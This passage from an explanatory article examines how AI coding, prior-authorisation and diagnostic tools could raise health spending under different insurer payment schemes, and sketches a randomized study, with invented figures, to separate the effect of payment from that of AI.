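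The institute argues that even accurate coding will raise spending unless prices fall. Payers could cut the price of complex visits at practices where they suddenly become more common. Some insurers already use algorithms to lower payments for visits that seem too highly coded. If they apply these cuts to all clinics, those without AI will lose income even though AI never raised it, and those clinics are more likely to be small, rural or independent. Some insurers have paused or dropped such policies after doctors and state officials objected.

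AI may also raise the cost of prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks an insurer to approve a scan, drug or operation in advance. Each submission costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the doctor's side $20 to $30, or $60 to $80 in total. If AI halved that cost but led to three exchanges instead of one, the total would rise to $90 to $120. Workshop participants described automated exchanges of this kind, and the institute found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim.

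### What billing data can show about diagnostic AI

The Blue Cross figures don't show that better diagnosis raises spending, because coding software changes what a hospital writes down about a patient, while diagnostic AI is supposed to change what doctors know. The figures also can't show whether patients benefited, because insurance claims don't record how people felt or recovered.

Diagnostic AI could raise spending without leading to any extra tests or treatment. Bot Mutiny quotes insurers as saying that a secondary diagnosis may come from one laboratory value. If an AI correctly identifies mild anaemia that nobody would have treated, the diagnosis could move the patient into a higher payment category, and the insurer would then pay more for the same care.

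### A comparison that would isolate the effect of payment

To learn how much payment matters, researchers would need to vary the payment and the AI separately. They could randomly assign clinics to four groups, two that use the same AI and two that use none. The table gives invented figures for yearly spending per patient.

| | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | $1,000 | $1,080 | +$80 |
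| Fixed or outcome-based payment | $960 | $930 | −$30 |

Changing the payment saves $150 per patient in clinics with AI and $40 in clinics without it. The $110 difference comes from the way payment changes AI's effect.

Researchers can't use ACCESS to separate these effects because the organisations and patients volunteer, and the organisations differ from ordinary clinics in both technology and payment. Participating organisations also can't bill fee-for-service for enrolled patients, as Mondaq explains, so researchers can't compare the two payment methods for the same patients at the same time. The insurers that have promised to adopt similar payment by 2028 could provide better evidence by introducing it first in randomly chosen regions.

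For diagnostic AI, such a study could use CT blood-flow software, with some hospitals paid per analysis and others paid a fixed sum for each patient with chest pain. Researchers would count later tests, procedures and heart attacks as well as bills. Independent doctors would also check a sample of records to determine whether a hospital was finding more disease or only recording more of it.
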